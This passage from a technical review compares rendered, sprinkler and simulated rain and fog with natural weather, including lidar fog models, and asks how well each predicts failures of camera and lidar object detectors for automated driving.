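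The missing effects could explain this pattern. Haze and thin streaks mostly hide distant objects, which are small in the image. A drop on the lens can cover part of a car 10 m away, and a reflection can make it unclear where that car meets the road. ACDC's rainy images often show drops on the glass, which Tijink and colleagues did not render. In the heaviest rain from their own renderer, the overall score of 19.9 was close to the real one, but large objects again scored too high, at 46.8.

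For segmentation, the streak renderer overpredicted failure. At higher rain rates, SegFormer, FastSeg and GCNet all scored much lower on its images than on real rain images from ACDC. TPSeNCE, a 2024 image-translation method, barely lowered their scores, so it underpredicted the loss. The same three networks would therefore seem either badly affected by rain or almost unaffected, depending on which synthetic images a developer chose.

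Heavy rendered rain also made Cityscapes images less similar to ACDC's rain images than the clear originals were. Tijink and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which is how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a neural network extracts. The clear images had a distance of 118 from ACDC's rain. Adding rendered rain at 20 mm/h reduced the distance slightly, to 116, but 40 mm/h raised it to 147 and 100 mm/h to 299.

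ACDC's streets and camera differ from those of Cityscapes, so rain accounts for only part of the loss in the detector's score of 19.1, and the rendered rain that matches real rain could be lighter than 67 mm/h. Tijink and colleagues did not report DINO Teacher's scores on ACDC's clear images of the same places, either unaltered or with rendered rain added. Together with the 19.1, those scores would show how much real and rendered rain each lower performance on the same streets, which could remove much of this uncertainty.

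## Sprinkler rain on test tracks compared with natural rain

Unlike rendered rain streaks, sprinklers on a test track put water in the air, on the road and on the windscreen at once. The operator can also repeat a drive at the same sprinkler setting. It is still unclear whether this artificial rain affects a detector as natural rain does. *A Comparative Study on the Machine Vision Realism of Rainfall Simulation Methods* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared natural rain with rain from two sprinkler sites, three driving simulators and one image-generating network.

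The benchmark from Chen and colleagues contains 1,950 photographs from a car's front camera. Of these, 800 show varied streets, with 200 images each for dry weather and for light, moderate and heavy rain. The other 1,150 show a pedestrian 20 m ahead in 23 rainy scenes, 11 of them light, 7 moderate and 5 heavy. The thresholds are low, with moderate rain starting at 2 mm/h and heavy rain at 4 mm/h. A tipping-bucket gauge measured the rainfall rates. With the usual 0.2 mm bucket, such a gauge tips only once every six minutes at 2 mm/h, so it cannot measure how the rain changes from one photograph to the next. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their division of rain into these levels is imprecise.

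The researchers measured image quality with the Brenner gradient, which sums the squared brightness differences between pixels two apart, so sharp detail gives a high value. The "damage ratio" is the fraction by which a rainy image's value falls below the average for dry images from the same method. For detection, they ran YOLOv8, a 2023 network, and recorded its misses and the change in its confidence that the pedestrian was a person. A simulation method passed at a given level if its average fell within the middle half of the values from natural rain.

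| Source of rain | Damage, light | Damage, moderate | Damage, heavy | Confidence change, light | Confidence change, moderate | Confidence change, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, middle half | 25–54% | 45–71% | 41–73% | −0.016 to 0.038 | −0.067 to −0.003 | −0.019 to 0.071 |
| Sprinkler site A | Above | Above | Within | Within | Above | Above |
| Sprinkler site B | Below | Within | Above | Above | Above | Within |
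| Simulator A | Within | Within | Within | Within | Above | Within |
| Simulator B | Above | Within | Within | Within | Above | Within |
| Simulator C | Above | Above | Above | Within | Above | Above |
| Image-generating network | Above | Above | Above | Within | Below | Within |

When artificial rain affected image quality differently from natural rain, it usually degraded the images too much. At sprinkler site A, the images degraded less as the operators turned up the rain. At site B, degradation rose too steeply, from too little in light rain to too much in heavy rain. Only simulator A stayed within the natural range at all three rain levels.

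Simulated rain tends to lower detector confidence too little, the opposite of its effect on sharpness. This assumes that the change is the confidence in rain minus the confidence without it, as the paper's wording suggests, so that "above" means a smaller drop. In moderate rain, site A degraded the images more than natural rain did but reduced YOLOv8's confidence less. Sharpness is therefore a poor substitute for running the detector.

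However, the confidence results are weak evidence about failures. Natural rain changed the average confidence by no more than 0.026 at any level, and the levels did not differ significantly. YOLOv8 never missed the pedestrian in natural rain or in any simulation, because a person 20 m away in a few millimetres of rain per hour was too easy to detect. The five heavy-rain scenes were also too few to rule out frequent misses. A detector that misses the pedestrian in 45% of such scenes would still have no misses in five about one time in 20.

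Chen and colleagues rank simulator A first, followed by simulator B and sprinkler site B. Two of the three parts of this ranking measure image quality. On confidence alone, the image-generating network does as well as simulators A and B. The pass mark is also crude, because it requires a value to fall within the middle half of the natural values, and half of the natural values would fail that test.

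The comparison also did not match severity. The simulators set rain as a percentage instead of in millimetres per hour, and "heavy rain" meant 50% in simulator A, 90% in B and 100% in C. They also have separate controls for clouds, puddles or visibility. The ranking may reflect these settings as much as the quality of the simulators. The paper describes rain at the sprinkler sites only as light, moderate or heavy.

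### Why equal rain rates can affect a sensor differently

The meaning of labels such as "heavy rain" varies widely. Chen and colleagues call rain heavy from 4 mm/h, while *Perception Characteristics Distance*, which introduces a rain dataset from a track in Virginia, uses the term for 20 mm/h. A rate in millimetres per hour removes this ambiguity but doesn't determine what a sensor detects.

The rain rate R is the depth of water that reaches the ground in a given time. It depends on how many drops the air contains, how large they are and how fast they fall. Let N(D) be the number of drops of diameter D per cubic metre, for each small step in diameter, and v(D) their fall speed. Then

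R = (π/6) ∫ N(D)·D³·v(D) dD.

The factor (π/6)D³ is the volume of one drop. The extinction coefficient β, which determines how quickly distant objects lose contrast, depends on the drops' cross-sections instead:

β ≈ (π/2) ∫ N(D)·D² dD.

This uses the standard result that a drop much larger than the wavelength of light removes about twice the light that strikes it, because it also diffracts light passing its edge. Fall speed does not appear in the second formula. If all the drops have the same size, dividing one formula by the other gives

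β = 3R/(D·v).

Smaller and slower drops therefore obscure more at the same rain rate. At 25 mm/h, or 6.9 millionths of a metre per second, 2 mm drops falling at about 6 m/s give a β of 0.0017 per metre and an MOR of about 1,700 m. Drops of 0.5 mm falling at about 2 m/s give a β of 0.021 per metre and an MOR of 144 m. An object 50 m away keeps 92% of its contrast in the large drops and 35% in the small ones. A rain gauge would record the same rate in both cases, although each cubic metre of air contains about 280 of the large drops or 53,000 of the small ones.

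The two rains would also look different close to the camera, where 2 mm drops leave distinct streaks and 0.5 mm drops mostly blend into a haze. A detector that works well at low contrast but mistakes streaks for edges might perform better in the small drops, despite the poorer visibility.

Natural rain contains a mixture of drop sizes, most commonly described by the Marshall–Palmer distribution, N(D) = N₀·exp(−ΛD), in which small drops are always the most numerous. Λ decreases as the rain gets heavier, so large drops become more common. With the usual constants, the average diameter is 0.28 mm at 2 mm/h and 0.48 mm at 25 mm/h. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), a method for adding rain to lidar scans, calculates extinction from this distribution. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) uses a different distribution, cut off at 6 mm because larger drops usually break up. It also lets the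 user set the rain rate and the number of drops separately. Two simulations at the same nominal rate can therefore differ in the size and number of their drops.

Measurements confirm that rain rate and extinction are only loosely related. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) describes an earlier attempt to infer rain rates from the weakening of a lidar signal. That attempt's estimates differed by 55% on average from those of a disdrometer, which measures the size and speed of individual drops. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) also warns that models of extinction are more error-prone for rain than for fog, because the rain rate indicates visibility and drop size only indirectly.

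Sprinkler nozzles don't necessarily reproduce the natural distribution of drop sizes. In 2017, HM&Co, a hydrology laboratory at the École des Ponts near Paris, tested the rain system of the Sense-City climate chamber with two disdrometers and found that the drops tended to be smaller than in natural rain. Xia and colleagues found a concentration of small, slow drops at their sprinkler site. By the formula above, such rain should obscure distant objects more than natural rain at the same rate, so a track test would over-predict that part of the loss. Sprinklers may also produce too few of the large drops that leave visible streaks.

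Large drops can be too slow as well, because they need several metres to reach their natural speed. After falling a distance h from rest, a drop has a speed of roughly

v = vₜ·√(1 − exp(−2gh/vₜ²)),

where vₜ is its natural fall speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The PAVIN chamber, where the pedestrian fog tests took place, is 2.2 m high. A 4 mm drop that started from rest at the ceiling would reach about 5.8 m/s at the floor, compared with 8.8 m/s in natural rain. At the same rain rate, the air near the floor would then hold half as many such drops again as it should. Water leaving a pressurised nozzle already has some speed, so the actual error may be smaller.

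### Set and measured rain rates

Before drop size matters, the rain rate itself has to be right. ROADVIEW, a European project on automated driving in bad weather, measured the rain at PAVIN and on the outdoor track of CARISSMA, a research institute in Ingolstadt, Germany. Xia and colleagues report these figures:

| Site | Setting (mm/h) | Measured (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
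| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A detector that passes at CARISSMA's 50 mm/h setting has been shown to work in about 31 mm/h of rain. The same setting at PAVIN produces 39 mm/h, a quarter more than at CARISSMA. No single correction factor would fix this, because CARISSMA's error grows with the setting and PAVIN's changes sign.

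Errors of this size could easily distort a comparison with synthetic rain. Interpolating between the published rates in Tijink and colleagues' tests shows that rendered rain lowered DINO Teacher's average precision by 9.8 points at 50 mm/h but 6.2 points at 31 mm/h. If a developer compared perfectly rendered rain at 50 mm/h with a track set to 50 mm/h but delivering only 31 mm/h, the synthetic loss would look 57% too large.

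PAVIN's operators calculate the rain rate by dividing the flow of water into the pipes by the area it falls on, according to ROADVIEW's *Test Sites* page. This gives an average for the whole area and doesn't show where the water lands. The calculation also includes water that runs down the walls or drifts away, which may be why most of the measured rates are lower than the calculated ones.

CARISSMA has only 20 sprinklers, so the operators increase the rate by moving them closer together, which leaves less of the track under rain. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), a lidar dataset recorded there, lists maximum rain lengths of 112 m at 10 mm/h, 56 m at 25 mm/h and 28 m at 50 mm/h. The haze in a camera's view through all of the rain depends on both rate and length. The haze formula from Halder and colleagues' renderer, applied to the measured rates, gives an object behind the rain about 86% of its original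 contrast at the lowest setting, 89% at the middle one and 92% at the highest. The heaviest rain therefore produces the least haze over the full view, although more drops fall close to the camera and onto the glass. Real heavy rain would extend to the object and beyond.

Changing the nozzles can even reverse a trend. Xia and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Montalban and colleagues, who tested automotive lidars at PAVIN in artificial rain of 20 to 120 mm/h. The number of lidar points on a target fell at medium and high settings but partly recovered at 120 mm/h. Montalban and colleagues attributed the recovery to a different nozzle configuration, which changed the drop sizes, spray pattern and rain distribution. A developer who knew only the rain rates might have concluded that the lidars worked better at 120 mm/h than in ordinary heavy rain.

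Other sprinkler studies reviewed by Xia and colleagues also disagree about the trend. In two, the number and strength of the returns declined in rain. In a third, which used rain rates of 20 to 40 mm/h in a dark room, the returns weakened but their number barely changed with the rain rate. The studies used different sensors, targets and distances, so nozzles may not explain every disagreement. Still, the decrease in image damage at Chen and colleagues' site A looks like the same problem in a camera.

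### Rating the path a sensor looks along

Rain varies within a single sprinkler field, so Xia and colleagues assess each path through it separately. Their method estimates which natural rain rate a path best represents, how certain that estimate is, and how closely the drops resemble natural raindrops.

The natural-rain reference data come from a disdrometer in Zhengzhou, China, which recorded more than 10,000 one-minute samples over a year, at rain rates up to 20 mm/h. For each sample, the instrument sorted the drops into 32 size classes and 32 speed classes, giving a grid of 1,024 cells. In natural rain, the filled cells form a band that runs from small, slow drops to large, fast ones.

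The team then measured an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long under three nozzles, with five sampling points across and nine along. The resulting 45 grids fell into two main patterns. In one, larger drops fall faster, as they do in natural rain, while the other consists largely of small, slow drops. Both patterns occurred at the same sprinkler setting, which the facility calls drizzle.

To rate a point, Xia and colleagues average the grids of natural samples whose rain rate is within 10% or 0.1 mm/h of the point's. They compare this average with the sprinkler's grid using structural similarity, a measure originally designed for comparing images. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The score is lower if the sprinkler produced drops in cells that are empty in natural rain, or if the counts differ greatly.

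These realism scores w serve as weights for the equivalent rain rate of the path:

R_eq = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose one point has a rain rate of 8 mm/h and a realism of 0.6, and another has 16 mm/h and a realism of 0.2. The plain average is 12 mm/h, but the equivalent rate is 10 mm/h because the more natural point counts three times as much.

Xia and colleagues base the uncertainty on the standard error of the rain rates along the path. They increase the uncertainty if the drops are unrealistic, and again if a lidar responds differently than it does in natural rain. To test the lidar's response, they place a dummy 20 m away and compare the number of points on the dummy and their average reflectivity with values from RainSense, a set of 728 recordings made in natural rain with the same type of lidar and dummy.

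| Path | Average rate (mm/h) | Equivalent rate (mm/h) | Drop realism | Lidar response compared with natural rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 | Too many points |
| II | 15.8 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 | At or below the low end |
| III | 15.2 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 | At or below the low end |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 | Close |
| V | 6.4 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 | Too many points |
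| VI | 8.9 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 | Close |

Xia and colleagues recommend testing on paths IV and VI. The drops on path V are the most like natural rain, but the rain there is very uneven. The drops on the wettest paths, II and III, are the least like natural rain, so the middle of the lane, where the spray is strongest, is one of the least realistic places to test.

All six averages are above 4 mm/h, so this facility's "drizzle" would count as heavy rain on Chen and colleagues' scale. If their sprinkler sites used similar labels, site A's "light" rain may have been several times heavier than the natural light rain they compared it with. That alone could explain why it degraded the images too much.

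The recommendation of path IV seems sound, but the published uncertainty of 0.31 mm/h in its average rain rate looks too small. The rain rate on this path varies by about 1.9 mm/h around the average, so with nine sampling points an ordinary standard error would be about 0.6 mm/h, twice the published figure. The method fills in values between the sampling points, and counting those as separate measurements would make the estimate appear more certain than it is.

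Path VI has weaker support because Xia and colleagues did not measure its rain. They interpolated its rates from paths IV and V, which lie on either side. Averaging two neighbouring paths smooths out their separate peaks and gaps, so path VI would look steady even if the actual rain there were not. The lidar result for path VI was measured, however, and supports the choice.

The two best paths scored 0.43 and 0.46 for drop realism, which seems low. Natural rain varies too, so scoring one-minute samples of it against the same reference would help show how low these scores are.

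### What the lidar check establishes

In the lidar comparison, a dummy 20 m away on paths IV and VI returned about as many points, and about as strongly, as it would in natural rain of the equivalent rate. This comparison is valuable because it tests the sensor's response directly, with the same type of sensor and target in both kinds of rain. It also revealed a problem that the drop measurements did not, since path V returned too many points despite having the most natural drops.

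The check does not show that a detector would make the same errors. Xia and colleagues did not run a detector, and the number of points on a target may not predict whether a detector finds it. Removing a fifth of the points might not affect detection of a large, nearby dummy but might hide one at 80 m that had only a few points to begin with. The check also leaves out the false points that drops create in empty air, which could cause false alarms or obscure a pedestrian's shape.

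The check doesn't carry over to cameras either, because lighting and water on the glass matter more for them. Xia and colleagues chose lidar partly because camera measures respond to exposure and background as well as rain. Sprinklers can run under a bright sky, while natural rain usually comes with dark clouds, so a track test may miss the effects of dim light even if its drops match those of natural rain.

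The lidar results help to select the paths, so they can't be independent evidence that the selection works. Xia and colleagues recognise this and leave them out of their validation. A stronger test would be to choose a path from the drop measurements alone, run a detector there, and compare its miss rate with that in natural rain at the rainfall rate those measurements predict.

Such a test is currently possible only in fairly light rain, because both natural references stop at 20 mm/h. Of the seven ROADVIEW settings, only the three with measured rates of 8.7, 17.4 and 19 mm/h fall within that range. The data include no natural rain comparable to the most severe settings, which developers might care about most.

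### Newer detectors in sprinkler rain

*Perception Characteristics Distance* shows how much performance newer detectors lose in artificial rain on a test track, but it doesn't include natural rain for comparison. Its images come from the Virginia Smart Roads, where towers 10 m apart produced rain at 20 and 40 mm/h. The team checked the rates with a disdrometer. The targets were a red saloon car and a pedestrian dummy in a plastic poncho. The poncho protected the dummy but made it easier to see, so the team kept it on during the dry runs.

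The table gives average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, for five detectors from 2020 to 2023. Each score is an average over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, with both rain rates combined.

| Detector | Car, dry day | Car, rainy day | Car, rainy night | Pedestrian, dry day | Pedestrian, rainy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 51.1 | 36.7 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Grounding DINO | 55.3 | 48.4 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
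| DyHead | 53.3 | 46.8 | 14.4 | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| YOLOX | 40.1 | 32.3 | 10.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| GLIP | 42.1 | 28.8 | 13.3 | 9.9 | 13.7 |

By day, the detectors' scores for the car fell by 12% to 32%. Rendered rain lowered DINO Teacher's score by 13% at 20 mm/h and 24% at 40 mm/h, so the two kinds of rain seem to have roughly similar effects. But the detectors, streets and targets all differ, and the car was on average 14 m further away in the rainy images than in the dry ones. The similarity might disappear in a test that matched these conditions.

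Four of the five detectors scored higher on the pedestrian dummy in rain, even though greater distance should have made the rainy images harder. The dummy's average distance was 153 m in the rainy images and 108 m in the dry ones. The scores rose partly because the boxes fitted better in rain. When the required overlap was only 50%, those four detectors' scores changed by no more than about 3 points between dry and rainy images. Light may also have contributed. A loss from clear calculated with these scores would be negative for most of the detectors.

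On rainy nights, the car scores were 68% to 89% lower than on a dry day. The dataset has no dry nights, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from rain and how much from darkness. Streetlights raised the car score for four of the five detectors but lowered the pedestrian score for all five. A score from a rain track can therefore depend heavily on the target and the lighting, even when a disdrometer has confirmed the rain.

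### Track drives repeated in a laboratory

Repeating the same drive in a simulator removes many of these differences. *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap* (Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a scenario built on a proving ground and recreated in two simulators, each by day, at night, in fog and in rain. The researchers ran a production detection system for automated driving on the real and simulated video and compared its scores.

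*TWICE Dataset* (Novicki Neto, Reway and colleagues, 2023) is a larger collection of such pairs. A small car with a camera, radar and lidar drove on the CARISSMA track, and the team repeated the drives in the laboratory with a virtual copy of the scene. Some scenarios follow the European New Car Assessment Programme's safety tests, such as approaching a stationary car or a cyclist from behind. The dataset has 36 track runs and 42 laboratory runs in rain, 40 and 47 by day, and 42 and 48 at night.

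The laboratory used the same camera and radar hardware as the car and fed images into the system in two ways. With direct data injection, the simulator sends images to the car's computer by cable, bypassing the camera. With the over-the-air method, a real camera films a high-resolution screen, so its lens and sensor also affect the image. The simulator would still have to render the effect of any water on the lens.

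The team located the car and the targets by satellite positioning, then projected each target's position into the image to create the labels. A pedestrian hidden by rain therefore keeps a label on the track as well as in the laboratory, which avoids the bias of annotators labelling only what they can see. However, the team checked the projected boxes against those of YOLOv4, a 2020 detector, and adjusted positions where necessary, which might slightly favour similar detectors.

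Reway later combined several perception scores into one measure, G, of the gap between simulation and reality. The data came from more than two hours of track and laboratory drives by day, at night and in rain. G is positive when the detector did worse in simulation. It was mostly positive, so the simulations tended to over-predict failure. The over-the-air method consistently gave a smaller gap than direct injection. Reway concludes that daytime tests could justifiably move to the laboratory, but that bad-weather tests need better weather models first.

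Simulated images may be harder for the detector even in dry weather, so a positive G in rain does not by itself mean that the rain model is too harsh. Suppose, with invented scores, that a detector gets 90 on the dry track and 80 on the wet one, but 80 and 65 in the laboratory. The gap in rain is 15 points, but 10 of those are also present in dry weather. The rain model adds the other 5, because it lowers the score by 15 points, while the wet track lowers it by 10. To judge the rain model, a developer should subtract the dry daytime gap from the gap in daytime rain, and the dry night-time gap from the gap in night-time rain.

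The "real" rain in these pairs also comes from sprinklers. Novicki Neto and colleagues plotted the track's drop sizes against those of natural rain, but they measured the track's drops at only one point for each sprinkler layout, and Xia and colleagues' results show how much drops can change within a few metres. CARISSMA's measured rates suggest that track rain may be milder than natural rain of the same nominal rate. If so, a simulation that looks too pessimistic compared with the track could be about right for the road. If small, slow drops make the track rain harsher instead, the simulation would be even more pessimistic relative to natural rain than G indicates.

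## Simulated fog and rain in lidar data compared with measured returns

A lidar sweep produces a *point cloud*, a set of positions where something reflected a laser pulse, each with the strength of its echo. Fog and rain weaken the signal, so real objects lose points, and they also create false points in empty air. A simulation needs both effects to reproduce a detector's errors. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) notes that the usual models cover only the weakening of the signal, and that few models of the other effects include a check against real measurements.

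### What fog does to a laser pulse

In clear air, the echo from an object weakens with the square of its distance R, because the object scatters the light widely and the lens catches less of it from further away. Fog weakens the pulse again on the way out and on the way back:

P_fog = P_clear·exp(−2βR).

At an extinction coefficient β of 0.06 per metre, the MOR is about 50 m. A target 30 m away returns exp(−3.6), or about 3%, of its clear-air lidar signal, while in a camera image it would keep 17% of its contrast. This echo is as faint as one from the same target 180 m away on a clear day. At 10 m the target returns 30% of its clear-air signal, and at 50 m only 0.25%.

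The false points come from droplets that scatter part of the pulse straight back. A thin slice of fog at distance r returns an echo proportional to exp(−2βr)/r², so in the same fog, a slice 2 m from the sensor returns almost 900 times as much light as one 20 m away. If a lidar reports only the strongest echo, and the fog's echo is stronger than the object's, the object's point vanishes and a false point appears close to the car.

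False points are therefore unevenly spread. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) shows a foggy road with a hill on the left and open space on the right. The pulses sent towards the hill mostly measured its true position, while those sent towards the open space produced a half circle of false points from the fog. Some lidars also report the last echo, which is more likely to come from a solid object, but this does not remove all the false points.

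### Four lidars in the fog chamber

*A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) tested four lidars in Cerema's chamber. Two were Velodyne sensors with 64 laser beams and up to about two million points per second. The other two, from Ibeo, had four beams and about 44,000 points per second. All four used near-infrared light at 905 nm. The targets were 50 cm square panels that reflected 5%, 50% or 90% of the light. A person carried each one away from the sensors on a pole until the last point on it disappeared.

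When the meteorological optical range (MOR) was below 40 m, every sensor stopped detecting the 90% reflectivity panel well short of 25 m. Manufacturers quote ranges of 120 to 200 m for bright objects in clear air. Three of the sensors had detection ranges within half a metre of one another, and only the older Velodyne had a shorter range. The panels got wet, which made them shinier, so dry ones might have disappeared at shorter distances.

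Simple physics predicts this result quite well. Velodyne quotes a clear-air range of 120 m for a surface that reflects 80% of the light and 50 m for one that reflects 10%. Adding the fog's two-way loss to the normal weakening with distance reduces these ranges to about 22 m and 16 m at an MOR of 40 m. The 22 m figure fits the measurements. The published range curves leave out the darker panels, but the 16 m figure suggests that the maximum detection range would be several metres shorter for a pedestrian in a dark coat than for a white panel.

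The strength of the recorded echoes was harder to explain. The 5% panel's echoes were only about 20% weaker than the 90% panel's, although it reflected one-eighteenth as much light. Velodyne's sensors adjust their laser power automatically, so the recorded strength is a poor measure of the light that came back. The strengths also jumped as individual beams stopped detecting the panel, and Bijelic and colleagues could not fit an exponential curve to them. The sensor stopped detecting the panels before their echoes had fallen to its noise level.

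The lidar's automatic power control may also shorten its range in fog. The sensors ran at an average power level of 5 out of 7 in fog, and Bijelic and colleagues suspect that the software stops raising the power once it receives any echo, even one from nearby droplets. Manually raising the power extended the range, and using several echoes with an adjustable noise threshold added a few metres. A simulation that assumes fixed lidar settings leaves out this response to fog.

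### A simulation fitted to the chamber

For the Seeing Through Fog dataset, Bijelic and colleagues turned chamber measurements into a simple simulation. It gives each point a maximum distance at which the sensor could still detect it:

d_max = ln((L + g)/n)/(2β).

L is the strength of the echo in clear air, g is a gain that stands for the sensor's automatic adjustment, and n is the noise level. (The published formula has the fraction upside down, which would make the distance negative.) For the newer Velodyne, g is 0.45 and n is 0.04. If L runs from 0 to 1, as the size of these constants suggests, the strongest echoes can be detected out to 60% of the MOR and the weakest out to 40%. At an MOR of 50 m, those distances are 30 m and 20 m.

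Points closer than d_max keep their position but return a weaker echo. A point beyond d_max may disappear, with probability exp(−β·d_max), or move to a false position in the fog. Bijelic and colleagues chose g and n to match the chamber results, so the model's agreement with those results doesn't test it. Panels in the chamber also vanished while their echoes were still above the noise level, which suggests that the formula describes when points disappear but not why.

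The model produces too few false points outside the chamber. Hahner and colleagues applied it to a clear road scene at MORs from 600 m down to 10 m, and fog echoes became apparent only below about 25 m. In real recordings, these echoes appear in much thinner fog. A detector tested on this simulation at an MOR of 50 m would therefore have points missing from its input but hardly any false ones added. *DenoiseCP-Net* also uses a fog model fitted to chamber recordings, and it assumes uniform fog density.

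### Simulating the whole echo

Hahner and colleagues started instead from the model of the received signal in Rasshofer, Spies and Spies (2011), *Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems*. In that model, the signal in fog is the sum of an echo from the solid object and an echo from the fog in front of it. Hahner and colleagues' algorithm processes a clear-weather point cloud one point at a time.

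For a point at distance R with recorded strength i, the echo from the object becomes i·exp(−2βR). The algorithm then estimates how much light the sensor sent out by reversing the losses in clear air, which gives i·R²/ρ, where ρ describes how well the surface reflects. The fog's echo at each distance x, in steps of 10 cm, is

(i·R²/ρ)·b·∫ sin²(πt/2τ)·ξ(r)·exp(−2βr)/r² dt, with r = x − ct/2.

The integral covers the pulse's duration, from 0 to 2τ, and includes only fog between the sensor and the object. The sin² term describes the pulse's shape, c is the speed of light, and b is the backscatter coefficient, which determines how much light the droplets scatter back to the sensor. The factor ξ rises from 0 to 1 within the first two metres, where the receiver's field of view begins to overlap the laser beam. With τ at 20 nanoseconds, the echo at any moment combines light from a 6 m stretch of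 fog.

The algorithm compares the peak of the fog's echo with the object's echo and keeps the stronger one. If the object's echo is stronger, its point stays in place with a lower strength. If the fog's echo is stronger, the point moves along the beam to the distance of the fog's peak, multiplied by a random factor between a half and two. Without the random factor, all the false points would lie on a circle around the car. Finally, the algorithm stretches the strengths to fill the sensor's usual scale of 0 to 255.

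This reproduces the half circle of false points over open ground, which the chamber-fitted model does not. But the balance between the two echoes depends on ρ, which Hahner and colleagues set to 10⁻⁶/π for every surface. For a real matt surface that reflects half the light, ρ would be 0.5/π. They chose the much smaller value because it gave echo strengths similar to those in DENSE's foggy recordings, so this part of the model is tuned to data rather than derived from physics.

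Both echoes are proportional to i, so i cancels when the algorithm compares them. Because the simulation uses the same ρ everywhere, whether the fog replaces a point then depends only on the point's distance and the fog density. A white van and a dark coat at 30 m disappear at the same MOR, whereas a real sensor should lose the coat first. The simulation may therefore under-predict missed pedestrians in dark clothes and over-predict missed vehicles with bright paint or reflectors.

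The algorithm also returns one foggy point for every clear one. In real fog, a pulse can come back too weak to register, which leaves a gap. Fog can also produce a false point from a pulse sent into open sky. The simulation misses these points because such pulses return nothing in clear weather, so they are absent from the recorded data unless someone reconstructs them from the sensor's scan pattern.

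Developers still use the model. Mohamed and Huang adopted it in 2026, with the same constants, for the lidar half of their Clear2Fog pipeline, and they remark that lidar fog simulation has no established standard. Their detection tests used only camera images. *Fog-FWL* (2026) argues that such models give every beam the same fog, so they cannot represent a fog bank in front of one car, or light that scatters off fog onto an object before returning. It introduces a simulator that models uneven fog, along with 7,500 real foggy frames from a lidar that records the full echo over time. Researchers could use such recordings to check the fog's echo and the object's echo separately instead of judging them from the final points.

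### Lidar detectors on DENSE's foggy roads

Real fog reduces detection performance far more for lidar than for the other sensors. Bijelic and colleagues trained versions of SSD, a 2016 detector, on DENSE's clear-weather recordings and tested them in each kind of weather. The table shows average precision for cars at the middle of three difficulty levels, for single sensors and for a network that combines all four sensors.

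| Input | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Rain or snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Gated camera | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All four combined | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

The lidar detector lost 56% of its score in dense fog but only 4% in light fog, which is roughly what an exponential loss of signal should produce. An object 30 m away returns 55% of its clear-air signal when the meteorological optical range (MOR) is 300 m, but only 3% when the MOR is 50 m.

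Fog barely affects radar, yet the radar score rose from 8.5 to 13.6. Bijelic and colleagues attribute this to simpler scenes in bad weather, so the second row is not evidence that dense fog helps a camera. If the scenes had been equally difficult, the lidar score might have fallen by even more than 32 points.

False points can also cause errors in a system that has other sensors. When Bijelic and colleagues removed the lidar from the combined network, its score rose by about 6 points in dense fog and fell by about 1 in clear weather. A simulation without false points would probably not reproduce this effect, because losing lidar points alone would be less likely to cause such errors.

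Hahner and colleagues tested five lidar-based 3D object detectors dating from 2018 to 2020. They trained each detector once on 3,469 clear DENSE scenes and again with simulated fog added. For the foggy version, they randomly gave each scene either no fog or fog with an MOR of 600, 300, 150, 100 or 50 m. The table shows average precision for cars on real recordings at a 50% overlap threshold. "Chamber-fitted" refers to Bijelic and colleagues' simulation and "full echo" to Hahner and colleagues' own.

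| Detector | Clear training: clear | Clear training: light fog | Clear training: dense fog | Chamber-fitted training: dense fog | Full-echo training: dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 71.5 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 70.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 68.5 | 35.2 | 38.2 | 39.1 |

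Training on the full-echo simulation raised every detector's score for cars in dense fog, but by only 1 to 5 points. Dense fog had lowered those scores by 31 to 39 points, so the training recovered between 3% and 13% of the loss. For pedestrians, the training raised the scores of three detectors and lowered those of PV-RCNN and Part-A² by about a point each.

The gains also depend on how much a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as a detection. At the 70% overlap that the KITTI benchmark requires for cars, PV-RCNN scored 22.1 in dense fog after clear training and 22.3 after full-echo training. Two of the five detectors did better at this threshold with the chamber-fitted simulation. Hahner and colleagues argue that finding a car in fog matters more than boxing it exactly, which is reasonable, but the looser rule also favours their method.

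Even under the looser rule, the two simulations differ by only about 0.4 to 1.1 points in dense fog, although one reproduces false lidar points and the other hardly does. As the camera results showed, a training gain is indirect evidence of realism, and here it barely distinguishes a plausible simulation from one with a known fault.

Hahner and colleagues also tried removing false points. They kept only points that were both the strongest and the last echo of a pulse, since these should normally coincide for a solid object. This raised the clear-trained detectors' scores for cars by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The gain was small either because many fog points pass the filter or because missing points on the cars cause most of the loss in performance. The published scores don't show which explanation is right, so they can't establish whether a simulation needs more care in adding false points or in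 removing real ones.

### The comparison that is still missing

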